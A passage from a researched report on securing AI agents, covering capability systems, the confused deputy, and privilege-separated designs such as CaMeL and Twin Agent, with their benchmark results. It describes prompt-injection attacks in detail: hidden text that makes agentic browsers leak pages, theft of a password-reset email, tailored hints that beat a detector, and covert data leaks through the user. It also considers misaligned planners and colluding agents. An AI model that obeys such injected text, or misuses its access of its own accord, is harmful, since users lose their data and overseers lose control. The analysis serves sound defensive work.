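This took almost 450,000 lines of code, compared with about 3,000 for the OpenSSH split. Chrome used 9 to 13 per cent more memory, but pages took at most 2.25 per cent longer to start appearing. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's pages, and the new design mitigates such bugs even before anyone finds them. Reports of bugs that bypass the separation between sites fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after, and Site Isolation also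 mitigated those two.

Some gaps remained, mostly where websites depend on loading images, video and scripts from other sites. After the launch, the engineers saw 14 bugs that let attackers steal images or media. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, the protection covers all sites on desktop computers, but on Android it covers only sites that users log into.

### Whether finer compartments are the cure

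Supporters of the systems view can cite this history as evidence for their position. The compartments in the first browser sandbox were too coarse, and the problem shrank when engineers made them finer. Engineers could do the same for agents. Several readers who commented on Shlegeris's essay argue along these lines. One describes a company where some agents write code, others review it and others guard sensitive data, each with separate permissions. Another points out that fine compartments are more practical for models than for people, because a model can ask permission for every row of a database, a thousand times over, and an employee would not put up with that.

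Most companies don't give human programmers full control of their servers, even though the programmers would work faster with it. This weakens the objection, raised in the same discussion, that companies will choose a single agent with wide access because it will probably work better and cost less. A more serious problem is that two agents running on the same model might easily agree on a scheme to rob their employer, even if their permissions are separate, while an accountant and an electrician would struggle to do so.

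The browser case also had an advantage that agents lack. The web's same-origin policy already barred pages from one site from reading pages from another. Site Isolation strengthened this boundary, which websites already respected, and its filter blocked less than 1 per cent of responses. An agent's task often consists of crossing that boundary. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), who works on Chrome's security team, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Parker writes that a compromised agent with no restrictions could effectively bypass Site Isolation.

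Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents early in 2026. In their attack, a malicious page embeds a sensitive page from another site. When the user asks for a summary, hidden text instructs the agent to include the embedded page and type the result into a form that goes to the attacker. The attack worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. It requires the sensitive site to allow embedding, which many sites refuse. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for such an attack to work if the hidden text misled them. In these browsers, the separation between sites depended on the model's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security, but their agents could do less.

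Google's answer is to give the agent a narrower compartment for each task. In the design Parker describes, a gating function decides which sites are relevant to the user's request. Some of these sites are read-only for the agent, and it can also click and type on the others, so it can send what it reads only to that second group. The gating function never receives untrusted web content, which protects it from direct prompt injection. But it uses a model to judge whether a new site is relevant, whereas OpenSSH's monitor looks up each request in a table. The first version was simpler than this design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Chrome also asks the user to confirm steps such as payments and messages before the agent takes them.

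This should work well for the shopping trip, because a recipe isn't secret and the agent doesn't need to visit the user's bank. It helps less with a task that involves both sensitive information and an outside recipient, such as filling in a mortgage application from bank statements. The agent needs the statements and the lender's form at the same time, so the compartment has to contain both.

Bernstein suggested keeping data from different sources apart for as long as possible, then merging it in a small piece of code that programmers can check. An agent could follow this advice for some tasks. If a company wants the cheapest of ten bids, ten isolated models can each extract the price from one bid, and a few lines of ordinary code can pick the lowest. If it wants the best bid, taking account of quality, reliability and the wording of the contracts, at present a person or another model has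 to read all ten and weigh them against each other. A compromised model in that position could choose the wrong supplier without taking any forbidden action.

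## Confused deputies and capability systems

The email assistant that obeys a stranger's instructions is a confused deputy. Security engineers address this problem with capability systems, which are older than the term "confused deputy". These systems work well for ordinary programs, but only part of the approach applies to a language model.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy calls his account of it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

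1. Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The company wanted to know which features of the language people used, so the compiler also wrote statistics to a file in SYSX called STAT. To make this possible, the company gave the compiler a licence to write to files in its own directory.
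3. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler needed to write in SYSX. Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made. It could have refused names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could have refused the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and programmers would have had to revise the compiler whenever someone added another.

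A narrower licence would have only partly fixed the problem. The licence covered a whole directory when the compiler needed one file, STAT, and Hardy says that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. Under least privilege, the licence would have covered STAT alone. That would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. The compiler can't do its job without permission to write to STAT, so tightening its permissions further would not help.

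Hardy instead attributes the fault to how programs requested files. The compiler ran with rights from two sources, the user and its own licence. Its programmers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which rights to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some applications needed more than two sources of rights, and the command did not cover rights to things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

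### Joining the name to the right

The remedy is to replace names with capabilities, like those in Odersky and colleagues' system. In the original design, from 1966, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object and records what the computation may do with it, such as read or write to it. The computation uses an entry by giving its position in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that is not on the list.

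In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user passes it a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The compiler uses the first capability to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. A user without access to BILL or STAT has no capability for either file to pass to the compiler.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes two things that this changes. One is ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone worthy. A Unix program that asks to open a file has ambient authority because it presents only the file's name. If the program has to choose a key, its programmer can reserve each key for one purpose. Requiring a choice isn't enough by itself, because a program that tries every key on its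 ring until a door opens is as easy to confuse as Hardy's compiler.

The other change is that any request that refers to a resource also carries the right to use it. The program can tell what the right is for because it arrived with the request. This rules out the common case where someone names a resource they have no right to use. Miller and colleagues do not claim that it makes confusion impossible in general, and no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

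Ordinary computers already use both styles. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, and the program opens the files itself. Since the user could have typed any names, the program needs access to all the user's files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell, which interprets the user's commands, opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. That program needs no other access, although Unix still gives it the user's full access.

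The holder of a capability can also derive a weaker one and pass that on, which is called attenuation. For example, a holder with read and write access to a file might give a helper a read-only capability. So that it can withdraw access later, the holder can give the helper a capability to a small program that forwards the helper's requests, and switch that program off when the task ends.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the idea to agents that delegate to other agents. An agent's effective authority is the intersection of the capability sets along the delegation chain. Suppose a user allows a planning agent to read mail and the calendar, and the planning agent hands a scheduling job to a helper that may read the calendar and send mail. Only reading the calendar is in both sets, so the helper cannot send mail for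 this job, even though it has that permission from elsewhere.

### How a stranger acquires authority

Hardy's user had no permission to write to BILL but had the authority to do so through the compiler. In Miller and Shapiro's example of the difference, Alice has permission to read a password file and to talk to Bob, who has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has authority to read the file because he can get its contents through her. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), defined both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions.

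Permissions are easy to look up, but authority also depends on what the programs in between do. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to set an upper limit on authority. The cautious way looks only at the permissions and assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. The other also considers how some of the programs behave, and often gives a much tighter limit. If Alice is a ten-line program that sends Bob only the number of lines in the file, Bob can't get the passwords through Alice. Capability systems rely heavily on this, because a small program that people can read and check can limit what a large, untrusted one can do.

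For a language model, only the cautious limit is safe, because nobody can tell from its weights what it will pass on. In the email example, the stranger's only permission is to put a message in the user's inbox. The model reads that message, can read every other message and can write to anyone. On the cautious assumption, the stranger's authority therefore extends to the whole mailbox, even though the stranger is not on the mail system's list of permissions. Miller and Shapiro remark that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege means least permission or least authority, and the two differ greatly for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

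### An email assistant with capabilities

Suppose the software around the model gives it capabilities for each request instead of a login to the mail account. The table compares the original arrangement with three narrower ones, assuming the model completely obeys the stranger's hidden instruction.

| What the model holds | The most the stranger's text can bring about |
|---|---|
| The whole mailbox, and permission to write to anyone | Any message goes to any address |
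| Capabilities to read the new messages | The user gets a false summary |
| The same, plus a capability to reply to each sender | The stranger gets the contents of any new message, and other senders get false replies |
| A capability to read the stranger's message and one to reply to it | The stranger gets a bad reply |

The theft fails if the model holds only the capabilities to read new messages. The stranger's text can mention the password-reset email and an address to send it to, but mentioning them doesn't let the model send anything. Hardy wanted the same protection for BILL.

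Once the user also wants replies, the theft becomes possible again. The model can read only new messages, so an old password-reset email would be safe. But the attacker can request a password reset from the website just before writing to the victim, so that the website's email arrives among the new messages. The user's task justifies giving the model both the capability to read that email and the capability to reply to the attacker, and the model steals the email by using them together.

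A compiler with capabilities avoids the corresponding mistake because a programmer decided in advance which capability goes with which output. The statistics routine uses one and the debugging routine uses the other, and nothing a user types can swap them. A model makes this decision again at every step, based on everything it has read, including text the stranger wrote. Capabilities stop outsiders from directing the model to resources it does not hold, but outsiders can still influence which of its capabilities the model uses, and for what.

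The table's last arrangement largely removes that choice. Software starts a fresh copy of the model for each message, gives it that message and a capability to reply, and discards it afterwards. A bad reply can still do harm, for instance by agreeing to a price in the user's name, but the stranger learns nothing about anyone else's mail. The arrangement suits routine enquiries that the model can answer from the message alone. If a supplier asks what the two companies agreed last month, the model also needs the older correspondence, and a hostile sender could then ask for parts of it.

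Alternatively, software can decide which data goes to which tool before the model reads any outside text. The agent design CaMeL does this by working out the steps from the user's request alone. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also proposes using capabilities to authorise an agent's actions while it runs.

### "Inherently confusable" deputies

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre has taken up Hardy's term. Its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* warns security professionals against comparing the two attacks, as many of them do. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the website's command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

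David C argues that when developers mark outside text or train a language model to give it less weight, they are only imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

That is a forecast, and training may yet bring the success rate of attacks down a long way. David C's practical conclusions do not depend on its being exactly right:

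- Developers should assume that an attacker can make the model use any of its tools, and design for the harm that would follow.
- They should limit the system's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model.
- They should log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early ones may show up there.
- If an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

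David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't read the user's other mail. This would stop the theft, but it has the same drawback as the similar arrangement in which each copy of the model sees one message. To answer the supplier's question about last month's agreement, the model needs the user's access while it processes the supplier's text, which the rule forbids.

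### What three agent frameworks check

Many agents lack a much simpler safeguard. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents of all kinds, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The "capability gates" in the title control which tools a model can use and have little to do with Hardy's capabilities.

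The audit examined whether specific versions of the code check the actual values in a model's proposed tool call against a policy, and refuse the call if the check fails. All three frameworks restrict which tools are available, but none checks the values by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with whatever values the model supplied. They may check the form of a value, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit limits the types of action and uses a restricted key, but passes on the amount and the customer as the model gives them. Developers can add their own checks to these frameworks. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine what Stripe's remote servers do.

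Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code executed the call against a simulated payment system, and a companion test on LlamaIndex showed the same gap. ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic then placed in front of the tool, blocked the call. ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool and any restricted values are on their respective allowlists, any payment is below a ceiling, and the call has a key that guards against repetition where the policy requires one. The operator supplies the allowlists, and no model output may influence them.

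| Test of ScopeGate | Calls it should refuse | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tricks, such as look-alike letters in an account name | 48 | 0 |
| A model attacking over 40 rounds, with the reason for each refusal | 29 | 0 |
| Latam-GPT handling payments under attack | 10 | 0 |

Of the other eleven rounds in the second test, nine produced malformed calls and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten are too few to show much. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11 per cent of the time. Mellafe Zuvic built both ScopeGate and the tests. The prepared tricks exposed a fault in an early version, which had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number".

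The audit also draws on a companion test of how often models attempt forbidden calls. On average, the 12 cheaper models did so in 60 per cent of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19 per cent. One flagship, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. In a separate comparison of wording, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28 per cent of trials after a crude instruction, and in every trial after an instruction that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task. These results all come from one researcher's collection of attacks, but they are consistent with the worry about capabilities, because an attacker who knows what the user wants can make the wrong choice look like part of the task.

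ScopeGate does not use capabilities in Hardy's sense. The model still names an account in text, and the gate looks the name up. Hardy rejected checks on names for the compiler because nobody could list all the files it should avoid. A list of permitted accounts is practical for a merchant that pays out only to one or two accounts of its own. An email assistant could have a list of permitted recipients, but nobody could list everything its emails are allowed to say. A list also doesn't identify who caused a call. If it contains two suppliers' accounts, one supplier could use hidden text to redirect the other's payment to itself, and the gate would allow it because the account is on the list.

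### Authority to cause

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, proposes a test that does consider who is behind a call. Gallo records what the person who made the original request is entitled to cause, which may be more than they can do directly, and allows an action on their behalf only if it falls within that. Three cases show how this works:

- The compiler writes to its statistics file. No user asked for this, so it counts as the compiler's own action, and the user's rights are irrelevant.
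- A payment service moves money for a customer. The customer has no access to the bank's systems but is entitled to cause the payment, so the action is legitimate.
- The compiler overwrites BILL because a user named it. The user was not entitled to cause this, so the system must refuse.

If *C*₀ is the set of things the requester may cause, and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the sets that apply at each later step, Gallo's rule is

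*C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀.

Each step may keep or drop rights but never add any. A system must also be able to prove that each step followed from the one before. Gallo accepts that a capability passed with a request already prevents confusion within a single step, and the rule extends this protection to a whole chain of services or agents.

Gallo also proves that a system cannot have all three of these properties: access decisions depend only on which rights a program possesses, programs may hold rights of their own alongside those that come with requests, and confused deputies cannot occur. In Hardy's case, suppose an administrator with access to BILL asks the compiler to write there, and then an ordinary user without access asks for the same. The compiler possesses the same right both times, so a system that checks only possession must either allow both requests or refuse both.

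Gallo gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files. *C*₀ contains only summarising that document, so the system refuses the deletion. The email assistant is a harder case. If the user has asked it to deal with the mail, *C*₀ includes reading and sending messages, which is all that forwarding the password-reset email requires. To refuse, the system would have to determine that the stranger's message, and not the user's request, caused that step. But the model's output depends on both texts, and information-flow control has the same difficulty. Gallo leaves the method of proving causes to other work, and concedes that a manipulated program might claim to have initiated an action that a request caused.

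### Misuse without confusion

Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as a deputy that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. A misaligned model that forwards the password-reset email for reasons of its own does not fit this definition, because nobody has manipulated it. Hardy's compiler could not keep the user's rights apart from its own. A misaligned model could use every capability for its proper purpose, correctly identify who wrote each piece of text, and still misuse its access. The agent in the earlier invoice example pays the right suppliers from the right account, but it pays them too much.

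Limits on what the model holds still apply when the model itself is misaligned. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, for instance, refuses a payment to an unlisted account whatever led the model to propose it. Using a separate copy of the model for each message also still works, though less well. If 50 messages arrive in a day, a hostile one reaches only the copy that reads it and produces at most one bad reply, whereas a misaligned model is present in all 50 copies and could write 50. But the copy that reads the password-reset email can reply only to the website that sent it, so the stranger still cannot get that email unless the copies find a way to pass information to one another.

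## Agents built with separated privileges and how they test

An email assistant that starts a fresh copy of the model for each message can send routine replies, but it cannot do a job that draws on several messages or needs several tools in turn, because that requires something to keep track of the whole task. Since 2023, researchers have built agents in which one model does this and uses the tools, while a second model without tools reads the outside text. In tests, far fewer prompt injections succeed against these agents, though some of them complete fewer tasks. The designs protect the first model from malicious outside text, but they offer much less protection if that model is itself compromised.

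### A planner and a reader

The software developer Simon Willison described the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger could have written. It has no tools, and Willison assumes it may act against the user at any moment. A controller, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and moves data between the models.

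Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, then another to summarize VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to display VAR2 to the user. It receives the variable names but not their contents, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that could act on it.

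Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. The controller must never pass on free text, even a summary, because it can repeat the hidden instruction.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also protects only the choice of steps, not the data those steps use, a gap that Willison did not discuss at the time. If the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can substitute another address. The privileged model never sees the address, so it cannot detect the substitution.

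### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by labelling data. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", but these capabilities are not keys like Hardy's. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper on checking CaMeL's plans, they are labels that record where a value came from and who may read it. Willison illustrates the system with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". With some invented details, the request would run like this:

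1. The planner, a model that reads only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the meeting notes, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and their permitted readers.
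3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. The interpreter stores both, with labels showing that they came from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, whose label names the user and Bob as permitted readers.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter gives a policy function the proposed tool call, its arguments and their labels. The function checks whether the recipient may read the document, and answers "allow" or "deny".

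If a stranger has put their own address in the notes, the quarantined model may well return it, but the policy function blocks the document from being sent there. The stranger can't add a step to the program either, because the planner finished writing it before the interpreter fetched the notes. But the stranger could replace the document's name with that of another document Bob is allowed to read, and the policy would allow the wrong document to be sent to him.

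Labels can also stop the email assistant from including the password-reset email in its reply to the attacker, which capabilities alone did not prevent. In CaMeL, a reply based on both the attacker's message and the password-reset email would carry the labels of both. Since the attacker is not a permitted reader of the password-reset email, a policy can block the reply. The assistant could still tell a supplier what the two companies agreed last month, because the supplier took part in that correspondence and is allowed to read it.

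*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox can't make this distinction if it only decides whether the assistant may send mail at all, and recommends using CaMeL alongside a sandbox. It also criticises the choice of Python, because even restricted Python has features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs, and suggests a simpler language built for security.

CaMeL's main drawback is rigidity. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, point out that nothing the quarantined model learns can reach the planner. If the program runs into something unexpected, the quarantined model cannot tell the planner what went wrong. CaMeL may also ask the user to approve operations while it runs, and users may tire of this.

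In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how CaMeL affects an agent's performance on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, with attacks planted in the tools' output. Without a defence, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.9 per cent of the tasks, and 41.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9 per cent of the tasks. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and they reduced the planner's permitted attempts from ten to three to save computing time. But CaMeL's own developers had reported a completion rate of only about 35 per cent, so the reduction in attempts does not explain most of the loss.

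### What FIDES shows the planner

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, hides less from the planner. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance, and the system keeps a security label on the planner's conversation as well as on the data. In a simple version of this design, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the whole conversation counts as untrusted once the planner has read a stranger's email, and the policy blocks sensitive tools from then on. Hiding every tool result from the planner would prevent this, but it would also withhold useful information that poses no danger.

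FIDES therefore hides a result from the planner only if showing it would raise the conversation's label. For example, it could show the planner a calendar entry that the user wrote, but would put a stranger's email into a variable. If the planner needs information from the email, it can have a model inspect the variable under constrained decoding, which forces the answer into a fixed format. The planner could check whether the email proposes a meeting, for instance, and get back only yes or no. The stranger can still make that answer false, but cannot use it to give the planner an instruction.

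### Letting more information through

Some tasks need more than a few yes-or-no answers. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs has to know what the bug report says, even though an attacker could have written it. Later designs differ mainly in how much they let the planner learn from untrusted text.

Jacob and colleagues allow numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has checked. They built three agents this way. The shopping agent's reader turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. Ordinary code then gives the planner the median of each score. The calendar agent's reader converts the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots.

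These two agents lost no useful work, but the bug-fixing agent lost a lot. Its reader could pass on only the type of bug, the likely difficulty of the repair, and the files and line numbers that looked suspicious. In the first version, the share of bugs fixed fell from 49.7 to 14.6 per cent. In a version from May 2026, the agent also drew up several repair plans from this information. A model that had read the bug report picked the best plan, but it could return only the plan's number. This agent fixed 45.0 per cent of the bugs, compared with 68.3 per cent without the defence. The undefended agent had also improved, so the figures do not show how much the redesign contributed.

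*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a trusted agent that receives a short code, such as #DATA0, in place of any untrusted text. The agent can use the code in a tool call or have an untrusted agent with few privileges process the text behind it. Before untrusted data enters a sensitive action or the final answer, the system shows the user the data and its source and lets the user decide whether to continue. With the user's approval, the trusted agent may even read outside text and follow it as instructions.

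On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, this reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 81.4 to 61.9 per cent, and the share on which at least one attack succeeded from 81.4 per cent to zero. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever the system alerted the user, because the user might decline. The system raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every tool call. Willison had predicted that users faced with frequent requests would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and for such users the share of tasks with a successful attack would be above zero.

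Some of the lost work may be recoverable. Kim and colleagues examined 108 cases, across four models, in which the ordinary agent completed a task and their privilege-separated agent did not. In about three quarters of them, the trusted agent had mishandled the untrusted data, most often by using the codes wrongly. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

### The OpenClaw experiment

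Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an OpenClaw email assistant into a reader, which can only store a summary, and an actor, which can send email but sees only the summary. The summary has fixed fields for the sender, the subject, the content and any action items, but it still carries free text, which Willison's rule forbids passing on.

Cheng and Tsao started with 22,899 different attack emails from a public competition that Microsoft had run. A single agent running on GPT-5 mini resisted all but 649 of them, or 2.8 per cent. They then tried those 649 on three defended versions:

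| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Share of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with structured summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor with free-form summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

Taking the sending tool away from the reader clearly accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. However, the attackers' 100 per cent success rate against the undefended agent is by construction, because Cheng and Tsao kept only the emails that had succeeded against it. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of those emails might have failed on a second try even without a defence.

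The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. By Cheng and Tsao's measure, injected content leaked into 63.7 per cent of the reader's summaries. A filter only logged suspicious phrases, so those summaries still reached the actor. The actor did not act on the injected content, but the design did not guarantee this, and the result covers only one model on these emails. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive the summary or measure how well the reader and actor together did ordinary work.

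### Twin Agent and its short hints

In Hu and colleagues' design, an explorer model reads the outside text, and a second model, the safe agent, uses the tools. The explorer can see what the safe agent has done and sends it a hint about the next step. The hint is limited to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task, and a detector blocks hints that look like attacks. A short hint can be enough because the two models share most of their information.

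In bug-fixing tests with GPT-5.2, Twin Agent fixed 62.5 per cent of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent, and none of the standard attacks succeeded. An agent whose planner received no information from the bug report fixed no bugs. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent matched the undefended agent overall, but its success rate on messaging tasks fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent. The bug-fixing version cost about twice as much to run.

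This design relies on the observation that it takes a long text to persuade a strong current model to misbehave. Many harmful commands fit within 100 characters, so the limit mainly restricts how much an attacker can say to justify one. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit, longer hints improved the agent's work but also let more attacks succeed.

Hu and colleagues also wrote an attack for Twin Agent. They prepared short hints designed to persuade the safe agent, then added text to the bug report telling the explorer to copy one. In a separate test, the explorer copied the prepared hint every time. In the full test, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and in 11 of them, or 4.7 per cent of all tasks, the safe agent carried out the attack. They ran those 11 tasks five more times each, and the attack never succeeded, so they concluded that the failures were random. Even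 random failures are a risk if an attacker can file many reports. If each attempt independently has a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 62 per cent.

The next table compares the designs. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the undefended agent and the second for the defended one.

| Design | What the planner learns from outside text | Test and model | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
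|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Nothing | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| Simple data types | Two scores per product | Shopping, GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Simple data types | Time slots | Calendar, GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Simple data types, first version | Bug type and location | Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.3% → 0% | 49.7% → 14.6% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Nothing, unless the user approves | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 81.4% → 0% | 81.4% → 61.9% |
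| OpenClaw reader and actor | A structured summary | 649 attack emails, GPT-5 mini | 100% → 0% | Not measured |
| Twin Agent | Hints of up to 100 characters | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0%, or 4.7% under the tailored attack | 61.2% → 62.5% |
| Twin Agent | Hints of up to 200 characters | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the models, attacks and ways of counting differ. The 81.4 per cent for Prompt Flow Integrity is the share of tasks on which at least one of several attacks succeeded. Of the individual prompt injection attempts, 39.4 per cent worked on the undefended agent.

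The zero attack success rates also have different explanations. In CaMeL and the data-type design, the attacker's text cannot reach the planner, so cleverer wording would not help. In the OpenClaw pair and Twin Agent, some of that text can get through, and the result depends on how the second model responds. Hu and colleagues state that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. The two designs that best preserved useful work on open-ended tasks, Twin Agent and Prompt Flow Integrity, both depend on the judgement of either the model or the user.

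### What a hostile document can still do

All of these designs leave the model that reads untrusted documents exposed, so a hostile document can control what that model reports. In Willison's example, the user sees a summary directly from a model that has read a stranger's email, so the email can falsify the summary even though the tools stay safe.

An attacker can also trick the user into leaking private data. Willison imagines hidden text that makes the quarantined model encode the private data it is reading as a string of seemingly meaningless characters, then tell the user to paste the string into a certain website to get a funny picture of a monkey. A check on tool calls would not catch this because no tool sends the data.

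Some attacks need no hidden instruction. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and, as asked, runs its commands, which install malware. When they tested false data and injected commands separately on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, injected commands succeeded on 12.4 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and false data on 38.1 per cent. The two kinds of attack had different criteria for success, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model can be fairly good at ignoring injected commands and still act on false data.

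Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from the attacks they try to prevent. One of their examples is an agent that trades shares according to what people write on social media. An attacker could flood social media with negative posts about a company, and the agent would sell even if the reader reported the mood accurately.

Careful design can limit such harm. In the shopping agent, one dishonest review can't move the median score far if there are many others, and an attacker would need to write about half of the reviews to control it. This works because many independent people review the same product, so it doesn't help when an agent relies on a single bug report or invoice.

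### The planner is still trusted

The two-model designs contain the reader and trust the planner. Unlike OpenSSH's small monitor, the planner is a language model, often the same model as the reader. For instance, Hu and colleagues describe their two agents as nearly symmetric.

In Kim and colleagues' design, the trusted agent has full access to every tool, and in their tests it could read the user's private files directly because these counted as trusted data. The system raises an alert when a sensitive action contains one of the codes for untrusted data. If a misaligned trusted agent emailed a private file to an address it wrote itself, the email would contain no such code, so the system would send it without an alert.

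CaMeL gives somewhat more protection, because its policy functions check every tool call, whoever planned it. If the policy and labels are right, even a hostile planner could not email a document to an outsider whom its label does not name as a reader. But the planner writes the program, so it could still send Bob the wrong document, leave out a step the user asked for, or delete files that the policy lets it delete. The labels show when outside data has influenced a call, but not when the planner chose a bad plan on its own.

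Keeping outside text away from the planner does not protect against a backdoor or an ordinary mistake in the planner. Willison also warns that a user may paste outside text into the request without realising the danger, and the privileged model would then process it as the user's own words. In every test in the table above, the attack arrived in outside text, so the results provide no evidence about a planner that was compromised from the start.

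### Checking the actions of a model nobody trusts

Other designs trust no model and control only what the agent may do. Odersky and colleagues' compiler, for example, checks an agent's programs even if the model is working for the attacker. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested another such design, which assumes that the attacker is the agent itself or someone who has taken it over. The term "separation of duties" comes from an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction.

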